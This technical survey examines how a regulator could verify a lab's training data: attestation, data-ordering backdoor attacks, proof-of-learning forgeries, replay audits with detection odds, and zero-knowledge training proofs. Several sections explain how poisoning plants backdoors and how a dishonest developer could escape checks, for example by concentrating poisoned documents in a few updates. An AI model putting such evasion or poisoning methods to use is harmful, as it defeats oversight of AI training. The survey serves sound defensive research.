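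In September 2026, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported another physical attack, in which a circuit board costing under $200 lets the attacker forge attestations on one of Intel's systems. A simple software patch cannot fix the weakness. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that needs no physical access, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. This attack let a dishonest cloud host pass off an altered system as a trusted one, and AMD has listed firmware updates in response.

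Intel and AMD responded to the September finding by saying that physical attacks fall outside their threat models. That is reasonable for a product that protects a cloud customer's data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the customer relies on the cloud company to guard the hardware. But the laboratory that the regulator suspects owns the hardware. An attestation from a machine in the laboratory's building is therefore weak evidence unless someone else controls access to it.

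Cankaya would have simple devices hash all the traffic on the network links into a group of servers, rather than rely on manufacturers' attestations. The verifier stores the hashes and later picks some at random, and the prover has to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility where each side runs its own checking computer. Cankaya would put the devices on the external links because the internal links that carry stored data and model calculations are faster and cost more to monitor. A hidden document would still have to cross a monitored link once to get in, provided guards and inspectors ensure there is no other entrance. He expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

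### Harm from ordinary data in a chosen order

Even if the loader works perfectly and accepts only approved documents, the laboratory can still choose which ones to use and in what order. The membership claim would hold for a run that used only 5 million of the 500 million approved documents, all taken from one political magazine, or for a run that used every document in an order designed to do damage.

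Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested how much damage order can do. Each weight update follows a gradient, which is the direction of change that most quickly raises the model's error on a batch; the training program steps the opposite way. The method assumes that batches are random samples, so that the errors of individual batches roughly cancel. If g₁ to gₙ are the gradients of n batches at the starting weights and η is the step size, the weights after n updates are:

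> Wₙ = W₀ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ Qⱼgₖ + smaller terms

The matrix Qⱼ describes how the gradient of batch j changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second sum depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it, and the attacker tries to choose an order that makes this sum work against learning.

The attacker in the main experiments cannot see the model. During the first pass through the data, the attacker only collects the examples and trains a small substitute model on them. From the second pass on, the attacker ranks examples by the substitute's error and delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. One version of the attack only reorders whole batches. Another moves examples between batches, so that some contain only easy examples and others only hard ones. The ranges below cover four harmful orders.

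| Task | Accuracy with random order | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: small photographs, 10 classes | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100: small photographs, 100 classes | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews: news articles by topic | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

When the attack moved examples between batches, the image models reached even these scores only during the first pass, before the attack began, and then fell to nearly random guessing. Reordering whole batches did no real harm to the news classifier, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points when the researchers drew fresh batches for every pass.

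A laboratory has no reason to ruin its own model, so the backdoor experiments matter more here. The attacker wants the model to assign a certain class to any image with a certain pattern on it, but may use only unaltered images. The attacker works out the gradient that a batch of doctored images X̂ would produce, then searches the genuine data for a batch X with nearly the same gradient:

> minimise ‖g(X̂) − g(X)‖², where X contains only genuine examples

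With direct access to the model, Shumailov and colleagues got it to choose the attacker's class for 91 per cent of images marked with a flag-like pattern, with a standard deviation of 13 points between classes. They only had to try 300 random batches and keep the best. Training on doctored images achieved over 99 per cent, and ordinary training about 11 per cent. The attack barely changed accuracy on unmarked images. A pattern of white lines that altered just as much of the image worked for at most 34 per cent of images.

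Every image in those batches would pass a membership check with its correct label, so a membership proof cannot rule out a planted behaviour. The experiments used small models, and each backdoor linked one pattern to one class. Teaching a model a dangerous laboratory procedure this way would probably be much harder, because harmless documents would have to produce gradients close to those of a long, specific text.

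Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. They list places where an attacker could change the order of the data, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the code that fetches data in advance. A regulator who knows what the order should be can check the batches without inspecting any of these.

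### Deriving the batches from a seed

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* fixes the order in this way. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and the scheme takes the existing model as given, whatever its developer trained it on. In public mode the trainer publishes a random seed s along with its commitment to the dataset, and a generator turns the seed and the step number t into the list of examples for that step:

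> Iₜ = PRG(s, t)

Anyone can recompute Iₜ and check the inclusion proof for each example. In private mode the indices stay hidden, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the chosen examples lie under the root.

The scheme also limits how much of each kind of data the trainer may use. Every example carries a tag such as "medical" or "finance". Let M be a table of zeros and ones that records which example has which tag, let eₜ mark the examples chosen at step t, and let γ list the limits. The trainer proves that:

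> Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ, summed over all steps t in one pass

For instance, suppose a dataset has five examples, where the third and fourth are medical and the others are general. If a step uses the second and third, then eₜ = (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and M eₜ adds one to the general count and one to the medical count. The limits in the experiments included 12,000 general, 1,800 safety and 600 medical examples per pass. The formula sets only upper limits, so proving that the trainer used at least a certain number of safety examples would require another inequality. The proof counts tags, so it cannot detect when an example has the wrong tag.

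Each step's proof covers the choice of examples, the gradient calculation and the weight update. To keep this affordable, the trainer leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million. A chain of hashes links the steps:

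> hₜ₊₁ = H(hₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ ηₜ ‖ metaₜ)

Here Δₜ is the update, ηₜ is the step size, and metaₜ includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. If the trainer skips a step or swaps two steps, the links in the chain no longer match.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 200,000 English instruction-and-answer pairs and on a mixture of 120,000 English and Chinese pairs. At rank 8 on the English pairs, a server took 16.8 seconds to prove one step, and a laptop checked the 4.1-megabyte final proof in 181 milliseconds. The rounding that the proofs require raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.2 per cent. Private mode added 6.4 per cent to the proving time, and an attacker trying to guess the hidden examples from the proofs did no better than chance. When the researchers secretly altered the step size, the proof failed at once.

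They found no breach of the limits in any run. This mainly confirms that the software works, since it aborts whenever a limit is exceeded. The timings are harder to interpret because the reported proof for one pass covers 10,000 steps, whereas one pass through the English pairs at 64 examples per batch takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving on one server. The researchers also do not name the model they fine-tuned, so others cannot easily repeat the measurements.

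A seed limits the laboratory's choice of order only if the laboratory cannot choose the seed freely. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the dataset to prevent this, but a laboratory can still change one salt, get a new root and a new seed, and try again. This gives it little control. If a batch holds 1,024 of the 122 million sequences, the chance that a given seed puts a particular sequence in the first batch is about one in 119,000, and the chance that it puts two particular sequences there is about one in 14 billion. The regulator can remove this remaining control by adding its own random number after the laboratory has published r. In private mode, the trainer uses a secret number to draw the examples, so the regulator needs a commitment to that number before training starts.

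In *OVIG*, the model's owner fixes the order of the data in advance, so the contractor, who is the suspect, cannot choose it. The hypothetical laboratory is both owner and contractor, so the regulator's random number is more important in its case.

A laboratory that wants to change the data order during a run can keep a log. Xu and colleagues describe a ledger in which each entry lists the step, the document identifiers in the batch and a commitment to the new weights. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. But the developer writes the entries, and Xu and colleagues say that the ledger does not verify that the training happened as recorded.

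### Data that does not exist yet

Some training examples cannot be under r because they don't exist yet when the laboratory publishes r. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grading program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The record of one attempt, called a rollout, depends on the model's weights at that moment, so the laboratory cannot know its text in advance. The same is true of synthetic text that a model writes during the run. Synthetic text that already exists when the laboratory publishes r can go into the corpus like any other document.

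What the laboratory can commit to in advance is the procedure: the prompts, the generating program G, the grading program, the sampling settings and the seed. The membership claim then becomes:

> For every rollout x used at step t, there is a prompt p under r such that x = G(Wₜ₋₁, p, sₜ).

Here Wₜ₋₁ are the weights before the step and sₜ is a number derived from the committed seed. Membership means that a reviewer could have read an ordinary document before training, but for a rollout it means that an approved program produced the text, and a reviewer might never have read it. Reviewing the prompts gives only indirect evidence about the answers.

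The check also takes more computation, since the regulator has to run the model to reproduce x. Different chips can add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and one small difference can change a word and everything after it. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that fixes the order of operations so that different accelerators give identical results. But he warns that a failed match might mean a false record, a technical fault or a different computation, so the two sides need an agreed way to investigate.

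The laboratory can hash each batch of rollouts and log the hash before using the batch. Cankaya gives a similar example of a possible international rule, which would require developers to commit to every saved version of a model and its intermediate training data. The log lets the regulator later choose rollouts at random and rerun them. It does not stop the laboratory from generating a thousand answers to each prompt and keeping the one it wants, because each answer is a genuine output of G. The committed procedure therefore has to state how many answers the program generates and which ones it keeps.

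Rollouts can also contain text from outside the corpus, such as pages the model finds when it searches the web during a task. The laboratory can give the model a fixed collection of pages under r to search, or it can log every page and accept that reviewers will see them only afterwards.

A different model, often called a teacher, may write the synthetic text. If the teacher has learned from hazardous biology papers, it can explain their contents in new words in answer to a harmless prompt. That text would satisfy the formula with the teacher's weights in place of Wₜ₋₁. To rule out such text, the laboratory would also need evidence about the training data of the teacher and of any model that wrote text for the teacher.

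## Exclusivity: checking a training record for undeclared data

Suppose the laboratory declares 119,000 batches, every example in them has a valid inclusion proof, and the data loader delivered them in the right order. The laboratory could still have run ten further updates on other data and left them out of its report. It could also have added undeclared sequences to a declared batch, or started from weights already trained on a private collection. The inclusion proofs would be the same in all three cases, because each proof concerns one example that the laboratory chose to present.

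An exclusivity claim covers everything the accelerators did, so checking individual examples can't establish it, however many are checked. The regulator has to confirm that the declared updates lead from known starting weights to W*. Confirming every update means repeating the whole run, which a regulator can rarely afford, so it usually has to check only part of the run. A dishonest laboratory will try to cheat in the unchecked part.

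### What the finished model reveals

A membership proof shows that particular bytes are under the root r, whereas membership inference is only a guess, based on a model's behaviour, about whether a text was in its training data. Even if the guess were reliable, a regulator would need a text to test, and one looking for undeclared documents usually doesn't know what they are.

Ordinary performance tests can also miss tampering. In one *OVIG* experiment, researchers tampered with an image classifier's training so that it would give a chosen wrong answer for ten selected images. All ten attacks worked, but overall accuracy was 93.06 per cent, compared with 93.14 per cent after training without tampering. The regulator therefore needs a record of the training run as well as the finished model.

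### Proof-of-learning and forged records

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, proposed such a record to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the weights from the middle of the run, which are hard to guess because training is noisy. The owner saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings and the order of the data. An arbitrator loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training from there, and compares the result with the next saved set:

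> accept if ‖w′ₜ₊₁ − wₜ₊₁‖ < δ

Here w′ₜ₊₁ is the arbitrator's result, wₜ₊₁ is the owner's, and δ is a tolerance for noise. Jia and colleagues set δ at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data. To save computation, their arbitrator repeats only the one or two largest weight updates in each pass through the data. Honest updates tend to be small, and the forgeries the researchers tried were among the large ones.

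Other researchers soon forged records that passed. Choi and colleagues describe two methods. In one, the forger picks a sequence of model weights leading to the stolen model, then constructs data that would move the model from each point in the sequence to the next, so an arbitrator who repeats the training gets matching results. In the other, the forger falsifies only a modest share of the saved weights, which the arbitrator will probably miss because it can feasibly repeat very few steps.

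The forgeries also showed that regulation needs stronger proof than ownership disputes do. In an ownership dispute, proof-of-learning only has to resist forgers who use less computation than honest training would, since a thief gains little from a forgery that takes as much computation as training a new model. But a laboratory that has already trained a model on forbidden data might be willing to use that much computation again to hide it.

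Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, reported that nobody had repaired the weakness to forged records that survive retraining. They also slightly modified a known attack to break a newer kind of scheme, which checks only statistical properties of the saved weights. In their own scheme, the verifier constructs artificial data that would move a model along the recorded path, trains new models on that data, and chooses the claimant whose record leads to the most accurate models. This may help a court choose between an owner and a thief, but a regulator has only one record to judge. The scheme also does not examine the real training data, so it cannot show which corpus the laboratory used.

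### Why honest replays disagree

The tolerance δ is necessary because two honest runs can produce different weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trace the difference to the order in which accelerators add and round numbers, since adding 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 in a different order can change the last bits of the total. They trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA accelerator, with the same software, seed and data order, and its accuracy ranged from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent.

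Their remedy is for the trainer and the auditor to calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each intermediate operation. This removes most differences, but the two sides can still round in opposite directions when a value lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. If they were rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 on one machine would become 2 and 2.5001 on the other would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies its choice. This method produced identical weights on all three accelerators for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of the language model GPT-2 with 117 million.

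The auditor can then require the hashes to match exactly, and a single undeclared example that changes the weights will change the hash. Both sides build a Merkle tree over their saved weights. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first point of disagreement, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 sets of weights. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that point and the one before it. However, the auditor has to repeat the entire run first, so the method suits a disputed model better than routine inspections.

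### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues wanted evidence of exactly which data produced a model, at far less cost than a full repetition. In their protocol, the developer hands over a training transcript that includes the declared dataset D. If D* is the data the developer really used, the verifier should meet two conditions:

> Pr[the verifier accepts the true transcript] ≥ 1 − δ₁
>
> Pr[the verifier rejects a transcript with D ≠ D*] ≥ 1 − δ₂

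Here δ₁ and δ₂ are small error probabilities, unrelated to the tolerance above. The second condition should hold against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their protocol meets it, because deep learning theory is not advanced enough. They instead list known attacks and test defences against them.

Their first defence derives the random seed from the dataset:

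> s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ s_rand)

Here dₐ is the last item in the dataset, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that lets the developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one document changes both. A forger therefore can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody knows what the weights will be when training reaches that document. The last examples in the shuffled order stay out of training, and the verifier uses them for comparison.

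The second defence uses the fact that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just seen. For saved weights W and an example d, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as:

> M(d, W) = average error on the held-out examples − error on d

They then measure how much this value rises between one set of saved weights and the next. It should rise most for examples the model saw in between. To check the declared order, the verifier samples examples from one segment of the run and counts how many have a rise above the median for the whole dataset. If the order were false, about half would be above the median, and the chance of finding 80 or more out of 100 would be about 1 in 1.8 billion.

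A similar test sets an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out examples. Suppose the verifier chooses a threshold that a tenth of held-out examples fall below. If only 4 per cent of the declared examples fall below it, then at most about 40 per cent of them can have been missing from training (0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4). If this limit is too high to be reassuring, the verifier repeats the training for that segment.

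The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The researchers saved the weights every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each segment of data peaked in the weights saved immediately after training on that segment, and sampling 1 per cent of the data was enough to see the pattern. In the published Pythia models, the effect was clearer with 1 billion parameters than with 70 million, but it weakened towards the end of training.

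The tests also exposed more elaborate forgeries. When the researchers joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join and the model's memorisation of earlier segments stopped abruptly. Inserting artificial weights between the two runs would make the jump smaller, but those weights failed the memorisation test because no training had produced them.

Undeclared data are harder to detect. Choi and colleagues added 50 per cent more web text to one segment, and the memorisation test showed nothing unusual, because the verifier can only measure memorisation of texts it has and the model had still learned from all the declared ones. But the extra text moved the weights further than in neighbouring segments, and so did adding 5 per cent of computer code. The verifier could therefore flag such a segment and repeat its training. If the developer removed some declared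 data to keep the movement normal, the test for skipped data might catch that.

A segment in this experiment contains about 492 million tokens, so the 5 per cent addition was roughly 25 million tokens. Adding 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would add only 250,000. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions confined to a few segments, so it cannot yet find copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer might also hide a large addition by using smaller steps than it reported.

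The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as training. For each segment, the verifier measures errors on four samples, each containing 1 per cent as many examples as the segment. Measuring the error on an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This excludes retraining, and repeating one of the 18 segments would add 5.6 per cent of the training computation.

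The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot derive a seed from data that do not exist yet. If new data arrive in large batches, the developer can derive a new seed for each batch. Srivastava and colleagues say the protocol resists several known forgeries but warn that models may not always memorise recent data as it requires.

### A record of every update

Liu and Sharma move the replay into the training run. Their software, Training Witnesses, runs beside the training program and makes a record of each update:

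1. Before the update, the software records hashes of the batch, a short summary of the weights, and a hash of the optimiser state, which is the information that the training method carries from one update to the next.
2. After the update, it records the new summary and the new hash.
3. It hashes these entries together with the previous record and a random number that it generated for this run. From the result it derives a number between 0 and 1.
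4. If that number is at most 0.01, it repeats the update with a sealed copy of the training program and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once.

Because of this order, the laboratory must commit to the result of an update before it learns whether the software will check it. Replaying the update on the same hardware also avoids most of the rounding differences between accelerators.

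The summary, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, is the product θQ of each weight matrix θ and a fixed random matrix Q with fewer columns. The software can compute it much faster than it could copy all the weights. The summary recorded after one update must match the summary recorded before the next, so an undeclared update between two records would usually cause a mismatch. The laboratory would therefore have to cheat within a declared update, for example by recording one batch and training on another. The verifier can also compute the finished model's summary and look for it in the records.

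A training program can also contain data, so it could update the weights using text that never appears in a batch. Liu and Sharma guard against this by limiting the program's size. Their software compiles the update into a self-contained program and measures how large it is. The limit would have to be strict, since one megabyte can hold 250 documents of 4,000 bytes, even without compression.

Finding a passage's token hashes in the records suggests that the laboratory used the passage. Their absence is evidence that it did not only if the records are genuine and cover every update, and the search uses the same tokeniser. Each hash covers a fixed number of consecutive tokens, so the passage must also be at least that long. A paraphrase of a hazardous paper would not match.

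Liu and Sharma measured their software's overhead on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model split between two accelerators, the software increased running time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent, with 1 per cent of updates replayed. These measurements covered 100 million tokens, a small part of what a model of that size would normally train on. In separate tests, with changes spread evenly over the run, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

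The greatest weakness is that all five steps take place on the laboratory's own computers. A program called the attestor keeps the secret keys and decides which updates to replay. Liu and Sharma scramble (obfuscate) its code to make it hard to understand or copy, and assume that the laboratory cannot extract the keys or imitate the program. If the laboratory could, it might work out which updates the attestor would replay and cheat only in the others. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but would be slower. Liu and Sharma gave an AI coding agent eight hours to produce a false record that would pass as valid, and it failed. They did not conduct a full professional security audit, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do.

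### How many bad updates escape

If the software replays each update with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false update, the chance of catching at least one of b false updates is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ

| False updates | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 91.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
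| 500 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The length of the run does not affect the chance of detection. At the 1 per cent replay rate, a laboratory that cheats in ten updates has a 90.4 per cent chance of escaping. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, the software would have to replay about 37 per cent of the run.

The formula counts updates, and one update can contain many documents. With 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per batch, each update uses about 4.2 million tokens, or about 4,200 documents averaging 1,000 tokens each. Ten false updates could introduce about 42,000 undeclared documents.

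Even a few hundred undeclared documents can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the main experiments, the researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data.

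In a long run, 250 scattered documents would fall in nearly 250 different updates, and replaying 1 per cent of updates would catch at least one with a probability of about 92 per cent. But a dishonest laboratory could pack the documents into ten updates, which would cut the chance of detection to 9.6 per cent, or into a single update, which would cut it to 1 per cent. Packing them together may make the backdoor less reliable because the model has fewer opportunities to learn it. The near-certain detection that Liu and Sharma report applies only to changes spread across the run.

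The laboratory could also try again whenever the software caught it. With 500 false updates, it would need about 150 attempts on average to complete a run without detection, which would be too expensive. With ten, it would need only 1.1. Liu and Sharma therefore require the verifier to register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. An honest laboratory whose machines crash would need some way to show that a crash ended the run.

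Even the figures in the table are more favourable than the formal guarantee. A replay compares the summaries of the weights, the full optimiser state, and one weight chosen at random. Suppose a row of a matrix has 4,096 weights and its summary has 41 numbers. Someone could change the row without changing the summary, but would have to alter at least 42 weights. If a model has 2 billion weights and only those 42 differ, the random check has about a 1 in 48 million chance of choosing one of them. Since the software replays only 1 per cent of updates, the overall chance of detection is about 1 in 5 billion.

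Ordinary training on other data changes far more than 42 weights, so this worst case may have little practical use. Liu and Sharma also tested an attacker who knew Q and tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without changing its summary. The system detected every altered model they report. In exact arithmetic, some of these changes would have left the summary identical, so detection probably depended on small rounding errors.

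### Replaying on somebody else's machine

*OVIG* does not rely on software that the suspect controls. In its setup, a contractor fine-tunes a model for the owner and saves the training state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. After training, the contractor commits to all the saved states. A random number that nobody could have known earlier then selects some intervals, and a committee reruns the training in those intervals on its own accelerators.

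Rounding is a problem here too. The committee computes gradients from its own weights and from the contractor's weights on the same batch, then compares them. To learn how large a difference honest training can produce, the researchers repeated it on ten types of accelerator. They recorded the differences at a range of percentiles, because a single overall distance can hide a large discrepancy in a few weights, and set the limits at three times these values. Even without the tripling, the committee would have rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps in the main tests.

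The limits caught every shortcut that the researchers tried, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and changing a single token in the input. They also tested a contractor who knows the limits and adds as much of a hostile gradient as they allow:

> G_adv = G + λ G_target

G is the honest gradient, G_target pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, and λ sets the strength of the attack. Without any check, the attack changed 86 of 100 selected predictions by the language model Qwen3-4B. *OVIG* limited λ to about one millionth, which changed none. The researchers' version of the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues did not reduce the success rate, but it used segments of ten steps rather than the original 1,000. A distance check based on proof-of-learning stopped the attack when the verifier repeated single steps, but every attack succeeded when the verifier repeated intervals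 of 2,000 steps.

The cost estimate assumes a committee of five members, who each repeat the same 5 per cent of a million-step run. This adds 14.3 per cent to the cost of training. Saving the state every 2,000 steps cuts storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. However, the contractor trains only 24.9 million of the model's roughly 4 billion parameters, so a laboratory that trains all of them would need much more storage.

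Checking only a sample of intervals can also miss cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. The million-step run has 500 intervals, and the committee checks 25. If the contractor confines its cheating to one interval, the committee has a 5 per cent chance of checking it, however many of its 2,000 steps are false. If ten intervals were bad, the committee would check at least one of them about 40 per cent of the time. If 250 undeclared documents were scattered at random, they would affect about 197 intervals, and the committee would almost certainly check one. It would detect the documents only if they changed the gradients by more than the limits allow.

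*OVIG* claims to detect only deviations that visibly affect the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimiser state. It also assumes that most committee members are honest and lets them see the training data, which the hypothetical laboratory wants to keep secret. A financial deposit discourages cheating. For the modelled run, about $493 is enough if the committee checks 5 per cent of the intervals, but this figure depends on what the contractor would gain by cheating. A deposit that may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing costs could be too small to deter a laboratory that wants a forbidden capability, because the laboratory could value that capability at far more than $493.

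### Starting weights as a source of hidden data

Even a perfect record of every update doesn't show where the starting weights came from. Choi and colleagues point out that statistical tests of whether these weights look random are too loose to rule out carefully chosen weights. Their verifier instead regenerates the starting weights from the random seed and checks that they match. To pass this check, a forger would have to find a seed whose starting weights lead to the finished model after honest training on the false dataset.

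Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that this is extremely hard. In most neural networks, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Ordinary random initialisation and training favour no arrangement of the units over another, so a run from a new random start is unlikely to end at the one in the finished model. A layer of only 13 units has about 6.2 billion arrangements, more than the 4.3 billion possible values of s_rand. The argument fails for some simple models, such as those with a single linear layer, where every start can lead to nearly the same result.

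Fine-tuning starts from trained weights, which a verifier cannot regenerate from a random seed. *OVIG* commits to the starting model, which prevents anyone from replacing it later but does not show what its developer trained it on. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the full starting state and assume that inspection would reveal any large amount of hidden information. This assumption is strong because nobody can reliably read a list of training documents from a model's weights.

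The regulator could ask for a record of the run that produced the starting weights, and of every earlier run, back to weights generated from a seed. Each record would need its own committed corpus and checks. If the laboratory started from a downloaded model whose developer kept no such record, it could prove exclusivity only for the training it added.

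## Cryptographic proofs of training on committed data

A replay audit checks only some of the updates, and the regulator has to trust either the laboratory's machine or a committee that sees the data. A cryptographic proof of training could remove both limits. After training the model, the laboratory would produce a short file showing that every update followed the stated procedure on the committed corpus. The regulator could check the file without seeing the data. Researchers have built such proofs for small models and for single fine-tuning steps of large ones, but not yet for the full training of a large language model.

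### The statement

Let r be the Merkle root of the corpus C, and let c be a commitment to the final weights W\*. The settings M include the random seed and the rule that selects each batch. Train(C, W₀, M) stands for the whole computation: turning documents into batches and applying the update procedure U to each batch in turn, starting from W₀. The laboratory proves:

> The laboratory knows a corpus C and weights W\* such that C has root r, W\* has commitment c, and W\* = Train(C, W₀, M).

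The regulator sees r, c and M. The corpus, the weights and all intermediate values can stay secret. If W₀ comes from a public seed, this statement covers both membership and exclusivity, because the computation can use only declared batches.

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) state completeness and soundness as probabilities. They use a security parameter λ, which sets the strength of the cryptography, and a quantity negl(λ) that quickly approaches zero as λ grows:

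Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement with probability at least 1 − negl(λ). Soundness means that no efficient prover convinces the verifier of a false statement with probability above negl(λ).

Cryptographers define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that has no access to the secret values but produces records that no efficient test can distinguish from those of a real proof. The regulator could work out anything from the simulator's records that it could work out from a real proof.

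Ordinary soundness is too weak here because it guarantees only that some corpus under r produces W\*. A root has only 32 bytes, so a vast number of possible corpora share each root, although nobody can find two of them. One of these unknown corpora might produce W\*, which would make the claim true even if the laboratory had trained on something else. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision-tree models, requires knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who produces a valid proof must know a suitable dataset. Cryptographers say that a prover "knows" a dataset if some procedure could extract it from the prover. Since the laboratory cannot find a second corpus with root r, the corpus it knows must be the committed one.

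### One update as a set of equations

The prover first expresses the training computation as equations over a finite field, which usually means whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p. If p were 97, −8 would be written as 89. Real systems use much larger primes.

Suppose a model has a single weight w = 3 and predicts y = w·x. A training example has the input x = 2 and the correct answer z = 10. The error is half the squared difference between y and z, and the step size is 1/8. One update has three parts:

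| Part | Calculation | Equation to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass: make a prediction | y = 3 × 2 = 6 | y = w·x |
| Backward pass: find the gradient | g = (6 − 10) × 2 = −8 | g = (y − z)·x |
| Weight update: step against the gradient | w′ = 3 + 8/8 = 4 | 8(w − w′) = g |

With the new weight, the model predicts 8, which is closer to 10. The laboratory commits to all six values and proves that they satisfy the three equations without revealing them. It also proves that x and z come from a document under r, and that w is the weight it committed to after the previous update.

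Large models need too many equations for anyone to check one by one. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications. Many systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a very long sum with a few questions. Suppose the laboratory claims that V is the sum of a polynomial f over two bits:

> V = f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1)

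The laboratory sends the polynomial q₁(X) = f(X,0) + f(X,1), and the regulator checks that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = V. The regulator then picks a random number a. The laboratory replies with q₂(X) = f(a,X), and the regulator checks that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = q₁(a). Finally, the regulator picks a random b and uses the commitments to check that q₂(b) = f(a,b).

If V is false, the laboratory must send a false q₁ to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at at most k points, so a false q₁ will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point in a large field. Each round handles one bit, so a sum of 69 billion terms takes 36 rounds.

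Neural networks also contain steps that are not additions or multiplications. A common one, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, handle it by having the prover supply the absolute value m of each number u, and a sign bit b that is 1 if u is positive and 0 if it is negative. If h is the output of ReLU, and g_h and g_u are the gradients after and before it in the network, then:

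> u = m(2b − 1), h = m·b, g_u = g_h·b

For u = −5, m is 5 and b is 0, so the output and the gradient passed back are both zero. Using the same bit b in both the forward and backward passes keeps them consistent. For other functions, such as exponentials, the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

To cover a whole training run, the laboratory chains the updates. The proof for update t shows that the weights under commitment cₜ result from applying U to the weights under cₜ₋₁, and the next proof starts from cₜ. Without a way to combine these proofs, the regulator would have to check thousands of them, so some systems use recursion: each new proof also shows that the previous proof passed verification. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a recursive system called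 Kaizen. Its final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of updates or the size of the dataset.

### Measured costs

Garg and colleagues set out this kind of proof in 2023. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe the practical protocols of that period as largely restricted to demonstration models such as logistic regression, a simple statistical method for sorting items into two classes. Later systems handle neural networks:

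| System | Model | What the prover covers | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | One update on 64 images | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million parameters | One update on 16 images, with recursion | 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning update | 122 to 249 seconds |

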